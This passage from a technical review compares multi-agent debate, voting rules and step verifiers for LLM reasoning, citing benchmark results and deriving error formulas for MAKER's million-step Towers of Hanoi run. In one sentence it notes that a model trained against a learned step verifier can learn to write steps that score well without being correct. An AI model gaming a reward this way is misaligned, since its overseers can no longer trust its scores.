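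The share of puzzles with every role correct rose from 17.3% before the debate to 69.3% after it with four characters, from 6.0% to 46.7% with six, and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight. Wu and colleagues did not compare these results with a vote that used the same amount of computation. The agents also reconsidered each character during the debate, so some of the improvement may have come from extra thinking and not from reading what the others wrote. The first vote was also a low baseline, since the average agent working alone solved 35.3% of the four-character puzzles, about twice as many as the vote.

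This protocol is close to step-level voting, because the agents discuss one part of the problem at a time and vote on each part separately. But they vote only at the end, and an agent that disagrees about the first character keeps its own view while working on the second.

Stronger models were better at resisting a wrong majority. When most of the group was wrong about a character, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended the round with the right role 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only 3.6%. Agents that started in a correct majority stayed correct more than 97% of the time. Changes from a wrong majority to the right answer were rare, but they were the most strongly linked to a group's final accuracy.

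Groups of different models seem to correct themselves more often than groups of copies of one model. In the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, debate overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities in mixed groups, compared with 42.9% among copies. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) proposes using the debate record as well as the votes to decide when to overrule the majority.

Debate can also overturn a correct majority. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten three-agent teams made up of different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. On common-sense questions, debate lowered the accuracy of all ten teams, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. On MMLU, a set of academic multiple-choice questions, it lowered the accuracy of seven. The largest drop was from 40.0% to 28.0%,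 for a team with one Llama agent and two weaker Mistral agents. On GSM8K, debate raised the accuracy of six of the ten. The researchers had not given any agent false information or told it to mislead the others. Agents often gave up correct answers after reading incorrect reasoning.

### Voting and consensus rules

A debate can also end when enough agents agree, without a formal vote. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared four voting rules with three consensus rules in *Voting or Consensus?*, in debates among three agents with different expert personas. Under the consensus rules, each agent says whether it agrees with the previous message, and the debate stops when a majority, a supermajority or all of them agree. Under the voting rules, the agents discuss the problem for three rounds and then vote on their proposed solutions. Depending on the rule, they cast one vote each, rank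 the solutions, divide points among them or approve as many as they like.

The table gives average scores for each family of rules with two sizes of Llama 3. It leaves out approval voting, which often failed to produce a winner. With the 8B model on MMLU, 59% of approval votes were still undecided when the debate reached its five-round limit, because agents tended to approve nearly everything.

| Benchmark | Voting, 8B | Consensus, 8B | Voting, 70B | Consensus, 70B |
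|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend voting for reasoning tasks (the last three) and consensus for knowledge tasks. With the 8B model, voting beat consensus by an average of 13.2 points on the reasoning tasks, but two-thirds of that lead came from the murder mysteries, where the small model had failed to follow the prompt under the consensus rules. With the 70B model, the gap on the murder mysteries disappeared and the average lead fell to 4.4 points, nearly all of it from SQuAD. On the knowledge tasks, consensus led by 2.8 points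 with the small model and 0.7 with the large one. The evidence for matching the decision rule to the task is therefore weak, except perhaps for reading comprehension.

Accuracy also depended on how much the agents communicated. On StrategyQA with the 8B model, it tended to rise slightly with more agents and fall slightly with more rounds. It rose by 3.3 points when every agent wrote its own first draft, instead of the first agent writing one for the rest to improve. It rose by 7.4 points when agents also stopped discussing and saw only the solutions from the previous round. When agents shared their reasoning but not their solutions, accuracy fell by 6.4 points and their answers became more alike.

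### Equal budgets

Debates use more computation than votes with the same number of agents. Ferreira and colleagues therefore compared the two methods at nine responses each, using 23 open models with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. In the debate, three agents answered and then revised twice, while the vote used nine independent responses. Over four benchmarks, a single agent averaged 80.4%, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%.

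The two methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate took 1.6 times as long and processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because the agents had to read one another's responses. In a separate test of ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% for the first answers to 87.2% after one exchange and then stayed flat. Ferreira and colleagues also found that long transcripts had been exceeding the models' input limits without warning. Before they corrected this, debate had appeared 1.8 points worse than voting.

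Other comparisons on small models also found little difference between debate and voting. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared debate with self-consistency at six token budgets and found gaps between −0.40 and +0.67 points. Debate beat a single long chain of thought, for example by 91.4% to 81.5% with Falcon3-7B on GSM8K, but self-consistency had the same advantage without communication between agents. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate beat voting only slightly on average, because many of its wins and losses cancelled out.

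Some of the apparent benefit of debate may come from giving each agent another chance to answer. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested this by having agents revise their own work without reading anyone else's. On GSM-Hard, a harder set of word problems, Ministral-3-8B scored 24.7% with a single attempt, 48.3% after revising alone and 20.7% after debate. This was the worst result for debate in the study, but revising alone also matched or beat debate on hard MMLU questions with all three models tested.

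Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several facts. They gave each system the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. In the debates, two agents answered the question and criticised each other, and a third call to the model chose the final answer without a vote. In the ensembles, several agents answered independently and a judge picked one answer. The table gives average accuracy over two benchmarks and four models: Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

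| Thinking-token limit | One agent | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

On average, the single agent did best at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, and the three methods were nearly equal at 10,000. A limit of 100 tokens was too low for the models to reason usefully. There were some exceptions to the averages, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder benchmark, where debate scored 47.0% at 5,000 tokens and a single agent scored 41.9%. A prompt that encouraged the single agent to think for longer raised its score to 45.5%.

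Tran and Kiela argue that we should expect this from information theory. The agents' messages come from material that a single agent could have read in full. A theorem called the data processing inequality implies that the messages cannot contain more information about the right answer than that material does. An ideal reader of the whole problem would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. Real models are not ideal readers, and the argument does not show that one long attempt is better than several separate ones.

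Teams may have an advantage when a single agent has trouble using what it reads. In one test with Qwen3-30B, researchers replaced part of the text with random tokens. The single agent did better when 30% of the text was replaced, but a team that worked through the problem in stages was clearly ahead at 70%.

### What agreement is worth after a debate

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured how reading each other's responses affects the independence of agents' answers. They used groups of three copies of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 4 E4B. In a control condition, the agents went through the same number of rounds but saw only their own earlier responses.

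After three rounds, debate was 1.2 points more accurate than the initial vote with Qwen and Gemma. With Llama the gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. But all three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often than in the control condition, by 3.1 points with Qwen, 3.6 with Gemma and 7.4 with Llama. When a group began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the model.

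To estimate how much independent evidence a group provides, Batra and colleagues calculated the correlation *ρ* between the agents' being right or wrong on the same question. Three agents are then worth

3 / (1 + 2*ρ*)

independent voters. This gives three if their errors are unrelated and one if they always succeed or fail together. On questions where the agents had disagreed at first, three agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they had worked alone. Between 94% and 99% of the debating groups were unanimous by then, but their agreement was hardly better evidence than one agent's answer.

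Much of this influence comes from the reasoning that agents read. Seeing only a peer's reasoning moved Qwen agents towards that peer's answer about twice as strongly as seeing only the answer did. The agents' own reasoning seems to matter less. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading the others' responses, before writing any reasoning of their own. Among Qwen agents that changed their answer during a debate, 65.4% already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 22.3% in the control condition.

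## Verifiers that judge each reasoning step

Self-consistency and most debates end by counting answers, regardless of how each agent reached its answer. A *step verifier*, or process reward model, is a model that scores or checks individual reasoning steps. A system can use the verifier's output to weight votes, choose which step to continue from, or discard a chain of reasoning before the count.

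### Right answers from wrong steps

*Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GSM8K in which GPT-3.5 reached the right answer through wrong steps. The task is to find how much more likely someone is to roll a number above 3 on a six-sided die than to roll two even numbers in a row. The correct probabilities are 50% and 25%, so the answer is 25%. GPT-3.5 calculated them as 1/3 and 1/12, which are both wrong, but 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4, so it still answered 25%.

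A vote on final answers gives this chain the same weight as a sound one. That does no harm if the user only needs the number, but it matters if someone relies on the reasoning or if a designer uses final answers to decide which chains are good examples for training a verifier.

Counting has another weakness when a problem has several valid answers. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) proves that a plurality vote settles on the most common single answer, even if most of the samples are valid. Suppose 60% of samples are valid but split evenly among six answers, while the other 40% all give the same invalid answer. Each valid answer then gets 10% of the votes on average and trails the invalid one by Δ = 0.3. With *V* valid answers and *K* samples, the probability that a valid answer wins is at most

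*V* · e^(−*K*Δ²/2),

which is below 7% for 100 samples and below 0.1% for 200. Votes on steps have the same weakness, since a proof often has several valid next steps. A verifier avoids it by testing each candidate for validity, so valid alternatives don't compete with one another.

### Weights, search and votes on validity

Researchers have used step verifiers in three main ways. In a *weighted vote*, every agent finishes its chain, and the system weights each final answer by the verifier's score for its chain. In *guided search*, the model writes several versions of the next step, the verifier scores them, and the system continues only from the best one or few. In a *vote on validity*, the system checks the same step several times, often with copies of one model, and takes the majority verdict on whether the step follows from what came before.

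Unlike an ordinary vote on steps, a vote on whether a step is valid has exactly two options, yes and no, as Condorcet's theorem assumes, so the system doesn't need to group steps that agents have worded differently.

### A weighted vote

Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, introduced a weighted vote called DiVeRSe. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who tested Agent Forest.) They trained a small language model to read a question and a reasoning chain and to estimate the probability *f* that the chain's answer is right. If *m* chains end in the answers *a*₁, …, *a*ₘ and have scores *f*₁, …, *f*ₘ, DiVeRSe returns the answer *a* that maximises

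Σ *f*ᵢ · 1(*a*ᵢ = *a*).

With equal scores, this is ordinary self-consistency. In the library example, suppose the verifier gives A's correct chain a score of 0.9, B's 0.3 and C's 0.4. The correct answer, 225, then beats the wrong answer, 215, by 0.9 to 0.7, although only A gave it. But if two more agents repeat B's error and also score 0.3 each, the total for 215 rises to 1.3 and the wrong answer wins.

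A system can also skip the vote and return the answer of the highest-scoring chain, a method called *best-of-N*. In the example, it would pick 225 no matter how many agents repeated B's error. However, if the verifier scores even one wrong chain above the correct ones, the system can return a wrong answer.

To train the verifier, Li, Lin and colleagues sampled chains for 1,000 questions with known answers and labelled each chain by whether its final answer was right. In a second version, they also labelled the steps, using a program instead of human annotators. The program compares the intermediate results of a wrong chain with those of chains that reached the right answer. It marks the first result that appears in none of the right chains as wrong, along with everything after it. In C's chain of 240, 185 and 215, the program would accept 240 and reject the other two. Training then minimises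 *L*₀ + *αL*₁, where *L*₀ measures errors about whole chains, *L*₁ measures errors about steps, and *α* sets the weight of the step errors.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K with 100 chains per question. All three models are versions of GPT-3 or its close successors from OpenAI.

| Model | Ordinary vote | Best-of-N | Weighted vote | Weighted vote, step labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 21.3% | 27.0% | 30.6% | 30.9% |
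| text-davinci-002 | 61.3% | 62.7% | 68.9% | 70.2% |
| code-davinci-002 | 80.0% | 65.9% | 82.3% | 81.5% |

The weighted vote was best with every model, but nearly all of the gain came from weighting whole chains. Adding step labels raised the score by 0.3 and 1.3 points with the two weaker models and lowered it by 0.8 points with the strongest. With code-davinci-002, the chain that the verifier scored highest was right much less often than a simple vote, so the verifier was useful with that model only for weighting the votes.

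Step scores can still help a reader find a mistake. One problem asks for a man's profit after he spends $5,400 on packs of cards worth $6,500. The wrong answer of $6,500 won the ordinary vote. In the chain behind that answer, the verifier scored the earlier steps at 64% to 72% and the faulty last step at 40.5%.

The verifier was far smaller than the models that wrote the chains, so it added little computation per question. The methods being compared therefore used nearly the same amount of compute, not counting training.

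### Step labels and answer labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* compared the two kinds of training label on a much larger scale. Lightman and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 to write solutions to problems from MATH, the harder benchmark, and to act as two verifiers. They trained the answer verifier on whether final answers were right, and the step verifier on about 800,000 labels from people who had read solutions line by line. The step verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities.

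All three methods then chose from the same 1,860 solutions to each test problem:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Plurality vote | 69.6% |
| Best-of-N, answer verifier | 72.4% |
| Best-of-N, step verifier | 78.2% |

The step verifier performed best at every number of solutions, and its lead grew as the number rose. It regularly found correct solutions to problems that the model solved in only a few percent of its attempts, where a vote will usually fail.

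Weighting a vote by the step verifier's scores brought no noticeable gain, whereas in DiVeRSe the weighted vote was far better than best-of-N with the strongest model. The difference is probably due to the quality of the verifiers, since a weak verifier needs many chains to average out its mistakes, while a strong one picks a single chain well enough that counting how many chains agree adds little.

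The large experiment doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. The answer verifier's training set was about ten times as large, and the step verifier's contained mostly convincing wrong solutions that Lightman and colleagues had selected. They therefore ran a smaller experiment in which every small verifier trained on the same solutions with different labels. The large step verifier replaced the human labellers. Step labels again did better for every size of training set. Lightman and colleagues suggest that this is because an answer label shows only that a wrong solution contains a mistake, while step labels also show where it is. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found little difference on grade-school problems, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to the earlier study's smaller number of step labels.

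The verifiers were also tested on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each. The step verifier solved 72.9%, the answer verifier 63.8% and the vote 61.3%. Most of the step verifier's lead over the vote came from 84 problems in the AMC, a mathematics competition, where it scored 53.2% and the vote 32.8%. On the calculus, chemistry and physics exams, the vote beat the answer verifier, which was trained only on final answers, by 3 to 11 points.

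These comparisons give the vote and the verifier the same number of solutions but not the same amount of computation, since a large verifier also has to read each solution. If reading a solution takes about as much computation as writing it, a fair comparison would let the vote use twice as many solutions. That would probably not close a gap of nearly nine points, because a vote gains little from extra samples once it has hundreds. Doubling the solutions also doesn't account for the cost of collecting the labels.

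Multiplying the probabilities gives long solutions lower scores. Suppose a correct solution has 30 steps and the verifier gives each a 98% chance of being right. Its score is 0.98³⁰, or 0.545. A wrong solution with five steps, four of them at 98% and the faulty one at 60%, scores higher, at 0.553. *A Survey on Feedback-based Multi-step Reasoning for Large Language Models on Mathematics* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists two other ways to combine step scores, taking the lowest or taking the last. With the lowest, the correct solution would score 0.98 and the wrong one 0.60, but a single false alarm could give a good solution a low score.

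### Where the labels come from

To reduce the labelling work, Lightman and colleagues had labellers stop at the first mistake in each solution, and chose solutions that an early verifier had wrongly rated highly. They estimate that this kind of selection reduces the number of labels needed for the same result by a factor of about 2.6.

Other researchers avoid human labels altogether. According to Wei and colleagues, Math-Shepherd has a model finish the problem several times from each step. It then scores the step either by the share of attempts that reach the right answer or by whether any of them does. OmegaPRM looks for the first mistake by binary search, repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining steps and discarding the half that cannot contain that mistake.

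Labels of this kind depend on final answers, so they can have the same problem that step verifiers are meant to solve. In the die example, DiVeRSe's step-labelling program would treat 1/3 as a correct result because it appears in a chain that ends on 25%. Wei and colleagues cite later work that found such automatic labels to be lower in quality and improved them by also having a language model judge the steps.

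A step verifier is also a learned model, so a model trained against it can learn to write steps that score well without being correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises this objection and proposes replacing predicted scores with programmed checks where the form of a step allows them. It also notes recent work that trains step verifiers with formal verification tools instead of human labels. Both approaches are hard to apply to agents that act in the world, because it is often unclear whether an action was correct until the task is over.

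Step verifiers can also fail on unfamiliar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which existing step verifiers usually did poorly on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH. General language models prompted to criticise each step did better. Lightman and colleagues' exam results are more encouraging, but those questions were new rather than much harder.

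### Choosing the next step with a verifier

Guided search is the design most like step-level voting, because the system settles each step before the model writes the next. But a single verifier makes the choice instead of several agents. In the library example, if the verifier wrongly scores 230 above 240, every later chain starts from 230, even if most agents wrote 240. In a weighted vote, the same error would only raise the weight of B's chain.

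If a correct step is always available and the verifier picks one 97% of the time, the search does about as well on the ten-step problem as three agents voting at each step. On a hundred-step problem, it would succeed only 5% of the time. *Beam search*, which keeps several partial solutions at once, can recover from some of these errors.

Wei and colleagues report a 2024 comparison by Snell and colleagues in which beam search beat best-of-N when the compute budget was small and lost to it when the budget was large. Beam search may do worse with a large budget because a longer search gives the verifier more chances to overrate a bad step. With only a few samples, steering the model early may be more useful than waiting for a complete solution that happens to be right.

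### Voting on whether a step is valid

Ling and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 could check its own reasoning without extra training. When shown a whole chain, it accepted 97% of sound chains but detected only 7% of faulty ones. They then had it list, with each step, the earlier statements that the step relied on. A separate call checked each step and saw only those statements. With this method, it accepted 85% of sound chains and detected 54% of faulty ones, on average over six benchmarks. When each check included all the earlier statements, it accepted 66% of sound chains and detected 48% of faulty ones.

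In their full method, *unanimity-plurality voting*, the model writes ten chains and checks every step three times. The system keeps a chain only if each of its steps passes a majority of the checks, then picks the most common final answer among the remaining chains. If none remains, the system can answer "unknown".

The table gives final-answer accuracy with ten chains per question. The middle column shows how much of the difference comes from the new way of writing the steps.

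| Benchmark | Ordinary chains, vote | Listed premises, vote | Listed premises, checks and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.62% | 87.05% | 86.01% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 70.18% | 70.34% | 69.49% |
| MATH | 35.93% | 36.75% | 36.48% |
| AddSub (simple arithmetic) | 92.36% | 93.67% | 93.54% |
| Date (reasoning about dates) | 69.97% | 72.49% | 71.45% |
| Last letters | 81.60% | 92.98% | 92.60% |

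The checks lowered accuracy on all six benchmarks, by 0.1 to 1.0 points. They also added a lot of compute, since ten five-step chains need 150 checks and the simple vote needs none. At equal compute, this system would be even further behind the simple vote.

Ling and colleagues traced the loss on GSM8K to the problems with a close vote, about 8% of the total. On these problems, 49.4% of chains had the right answer. The checks removed 46.2% of those chains but only 40.6% of the chains with a wrong answer, so the right answer's share of the remaining votes fell to about 47%.

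Most of the right-answer chains that the checks removed did contain faulty reasoning. Including the faulty chains that passed, almost half of the chains with the right answer contained an error. Some of these errors were minor, such as citing the wrong statement as the source for a correct subtraction. Li, Lin and colleagues had people read DiVeRSe's chains and found no wrong steps behind the right answers. But they had looked at questions on which all three chains in their sample were right, and these were probably easier. Right answers from wrong steps seem to be common mainly on problems that are difficult for the model.

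Requiring every step to pass also makes false alarms add up, as small errors do in the ten-step problem. If a check accepts a sound step 90% of the time, it rejects most sound ten-step chains. Taking a majority vote of several independent checks at each step would prevent most of these rejections.

In practice, the extra checks helped much less. On AddSub, the system accepted 86% of sound reasoning with one check per step and 92% with ten, but the share of faulty reasoning it caught rose only from 38% to 40%. If each check had an independent 38% chance of catching a faulty step, a majority vote would catch fewer errors as checks were added, and only 28% with five. The nearly constant rate suggests that GPT-3.5 mostly gave the same verdict on a step each time, so the additional votes added little information.

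Checks of this kind also miss some errors. In one problem, a girl has 10 quarters and 17 pennies and receives more pennies, and the task is to find how many pennies she has now. GPT-3.5 misread the question and converted the quarters into pennies. Its later steps followed correctly from that, and the checks did not detect the error.

### Comparing chains where they diverge

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, a newer design that checks only the steps on which agents disagree. It splits the agents' finished responses into steps and merges steps with similar meanings into a tree, so agents share a branch until they disagree. At each fork, a language model called the auditor reads the shared steps before the fork and the next few steps on each side, then picks the branch with the better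 reasoning.

In the library example, the tree first forks between 240 (A and C) and 230 (B). If the auditor picks 240, it then chooses between A's 195 and C's 185. Picking 195 leads to the correct answer, 225, which only one of the three agents gave. An early mistake would permanently remove the right branch, so the system can also keep several branches open and compare their answers at the end.

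AgentAuditor settles disagreements step by step, but only after the agents have finished, so they can't continue from the winning step. If A had also made a mistake in the last addition, no agent's chain would be fully correct. A vote at each step could still combine their correct steps into the right answer, but AgentAuditor could only choose among three wrong answers.

Language models tend to favour a branch that more agents support, even when its reasoning is worse. To counter this, Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on pairs of branches from problems with known answers, where one branch led to the right answer and the other to a wrong answer. They balanced the examples so that the number of supporters did not reveal which branch was right.

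The main experiments used three agents and four ways of organising their discussion, including ordinary debate. The models were small versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Across four benchmarks, AgentAuditor was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote on the same responses. After an ordinary debate, for example, the vote averaged 56.3% and AgentAuditor 59.9%. A language model that read the full responses and chose between them scored 55.9%, slightly below the vote.

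Yang and colleagues also separated the questions that the majority answered correctly from those that only a minority answered correctly. The table shows the results on GSM8K.

| Method | Majority right | Only a minority right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| Judge that reads full responses | 89.6% | 6.7% |
| Model that solves the problem again | 76.9% | 34.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% |

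The way the questions were divided determines the vote's scores. AgentAuditor missed 2.7% of the questions that the vote got right and correctly answered about two-thirds of those where only a minority was right. At these rates, it gets more questions right than the vote unless questions with a correct majority are more than 24 times as common as questions with only a correct minority. On AMC problems, it scored 91.7% and 81.8%, but these percentages match 11 out of 12 and 9 out of 11, so they may be based on very few problems.

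AgentAuditor used an average of 973 tokens per question to reach a decision, compared with 1,762 for the judge that read full responses and none for a vote. A designer could use those 973 tokens to generate about four more GSM8K answers of the length that GPT-3.5 wrote in the Agent Forest experiments, although most of AgentAuditor's tokens are input, which usually costs less than output. Yang and colleagues don't compare AgentAuditor with a larger vote at the same cost. Some of the gain may also come from training the auditor on problems from the same benchmarks, whereas a vote needs no training.

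The advantage shrinks as the agents improve. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor added 3.3 to 4.1 points with the 3-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.4 to 0.7 with Qwen2.5-7B, where voting already scored 92% to 94%. The advantage also depends on the agents disagreeing. If they all make the same mistake at the same step, the tree has no fork there and the auditor never examines that step.

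## Voting on every move in a million-step puzzle

In the ten-step example, voting at each step kept most chains correct. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried the same approach on a puzzle that takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, used OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-mini model and completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the player must move the stack to the third peg. The player can move only the top disk of a peg, one at a time, and can never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

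Researchers at Apple had used the puzzle earlier in 2025, in *The Illusion of Thinking*, to test reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model had to write out the full list of moves in one go. According to Meyerson and colleagues, the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, after which their success rate fell to zero. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), from Cognizant, where most of the MAKER team works, puts complete failure at about eight disks.

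Small error rates are enough to cause this. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right has a 36% chance of completing the ten-disk puzzle without an error. With twenty disks, its chance is less than one in 10⁴⁵⁵.

### One move per call

MAKER asks the model for one move at a time. Each prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of every disk and a strategy that works for any even number of disks:

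- If the previous move did not involve disk 1, the smallest, move disk 1 one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that does not involve disk 1.

The model replies with a move and the position that results from it. A program treats the two together as one vote, so replies agree only if both parts are identical. At each step, the program works as follows:

1. It requests a reply from the model.
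2. If the reply is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, it discards the reply and requests another.
3. Otherwise it adds a vote for that move and position.
4. When one candidate has at least *k* more votes than any other, it accepts that candidate and uses the new position in the next prompt.

Meyerson and colleagues set this vote margin, *k*, to 3, so three identical replies settle a step, and the program requests more only if some differ. The first reply at each step used greedy decoding, and the rest used a temperature of 0.1, which adds a little randomness.

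The researchers call the second step red-flagging. A reply fails if the move is not three whole numbers, or if the position does not list each of the 20 disks exactly once. In early trials they used a program to repair common formatting mistakes, but they found badly formatted replies often came from a model whose reasoning had gone wrong.

Very long replies were a similar sign. One of the shortest replies in the full run was 256 tokens long. In one of the longest, at step 539,011, the model tried to move disk 2 out from under disk 1. It counted three legal moves where, under the strategy, there should have been only one, and it repeated the same reasoning until it reached a limit of 2,048 tokens.

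### How a lead corrects errors

Suppose each vote is right with probability *p* and, as the worst case, all wrong votes go to a single rival.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right option *k* ahead. If the rival has *j* votes, the right option has *j* + *k*, and the sequence has probability *p*ʲ⁺ᵏ(1 − *p*)ʲ. Now switch every vote in it. The rival wins instead, and this mirror image has probability *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ʲ⁺ᵏ. The original is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image, whatever the value of *j*. Since every way of winning has a mirror image, these are also the overall odds that the right option wins. The probability of accepting the right option is therefore

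*P*(step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

For *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 3, each step is right with probability 0.9986, so a ten-step problem comes out right 98.6% of the time. The lead rule uses about 3.7 votes per step on average. A majority vote of five agents always uses five votes per step and gets the same problem right 92% of the time. The lead rule does better with fewer votes because it takes extra votes only on steps where agents disagree.

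Against a single rival, a larger margin helps only if *p* is above one half, as with a majority vote.

### From one step to a million

If every step has the same *p* and errors are independent, the probability of completing *s* steps without an error is

*P*(task) = (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 2, a vote goes wrong about once in a million steps. Over 1,048,575 steps that is 1.05 wrong votes on average, so the chance of a perfect run is about 35%. With *k* = 3, a vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, and that chance rises to 99.9%. The table gives the same calculation for less accurate agents.

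| Accuracy of one vote | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | under 0.1% | 34% | 98.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 97.6% |

Solving the formula for *k* gives the smallest margin that reaches a target probability *t*:

*k* = ⌈ ln(*t*^(−1/*s*) − 1) / ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) ⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a long task, *t*^(−1/*s*) − 1 is close to −ln(*t*)/*s*, so *k* grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Adding one to the margin allows a task *p*/(1 − *p*) times as long with the same chance of success. That is 999 times as long when *p* is 0.999, but only nine times when *p* is 0.9. For a 95% chance of success with *p* = 0.999, twenty disks need a margin of 3. Forty disks, which take about 1.1 trillion moves, need a margin of 5.

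The cost follows from the same model. Each vote changes the right option's lead by 2*p* − 1 on average. Voting stops when that lead reaches *k* or −*k*, so its expected final value is *k*(2*P*(step) − 1). Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the average number of votes per step, which is close to *k*/(2*p* − 1) when wrong decisions are rare. If one call costs *c* and a share *v* of replies passes the filter, then

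total cost ≈ *c* · *s* · *k* / (*v*(2*p* − 1)).

Since *k* grows as ln *s*, the total number of calls grows as *s* ln *s*. With *p* = 0.999 and no discarded replies, the twenty-disk puzzle takes about 3.15 million calls. The formula also shows when filtering replies is worthwhile. Discarding 5% of replies adds about 5% to the number of calls, but if it raises *p* from 0.99 to 0.999, the margin can drop from 4 to 3, which cuts the number of calls by about a quarter.

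Meyerson and colleagues used these formulas to choose a model. They first measured each candidate's error rate on a sample of single moves, and found that it hardly changed as they added disks. Among the proprietary models, gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token and the reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors, but gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B was cheaper still, but the researchers passed it over because the service hosting it was less reliable.

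The formula leaves out waiting time. The votes on one move can run in parallel, but each move depends on the result of the previous move. At five seconds per move, a strictly sequential run would take about 61 days.

### Longer subtasks

A designer could instead have each agent write *m* moves at a time and hold a vote on the whole batch. A batch is entirely right with probability *p*ᵐ. Meyerson and colleagues compare it with one rival batch that contains a single wrong move, which has probability (1 − *p*)*p*ᵐ⁻¹. The odds between the two are still *p* to 1 − *p*, as they were for one move. But only a share *p*ᵐ⁻¹ of all batches matches either of them, and the model treats the rest as wasted. The cost is therefore multiplied by

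1 / *p*ᵐ⁻¹.

At *p* = 0.99, this factor is about 1.1 for batches of 10 moves, 2.7 for 100 and 23,000 for 1,000. Larger batches mean fewer separate votes, but that helps very little. For a 95% chance of completing the puzzle, batches of 1,000 moves reduce the required margin only from 4 to 3.

The factor of 23,000 does not apply to self-consistency. In this puzzle everyone knows the final position in advance, so the answer is the list of moves, and two lists that differ in one move out of a thousand count as different votes. Self-consistency compares only the last line, so two agents in the library example could add the 30 returned books before or after subtracting the 45 on loan and both vote for 225. Final-answer voting has a similar problem when every error changes the answer, as in the hundred-step example.

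The batch model also gives a badly wrong prediction in one simple case. For a task of 100 moves with *p* = 0.99, one undivided batch and *k* = 1, the formula puts the chance of success at 99%. The actual chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, because a margin of one means that the first reply wins, and that reply must get all 100 moves right. The formula compares the right batch with only one rival, which has a probability of 0.4%. It leaves out the other wrong replies, which have a combined probability of 63% and would also win if they came first.

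Because two agents rarely write the same wrong batch, larger margins reduce this problem but don't remove it. Once any wrong batch has a single vote, the right one needs *k* + 1 votes to win, so the true cost is higher than the formula gives. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption favours long batches. Correcting it would strengthen their case for voting on single moves, where every vote goes to either the right option or its rival.

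### Whether the errors were independent

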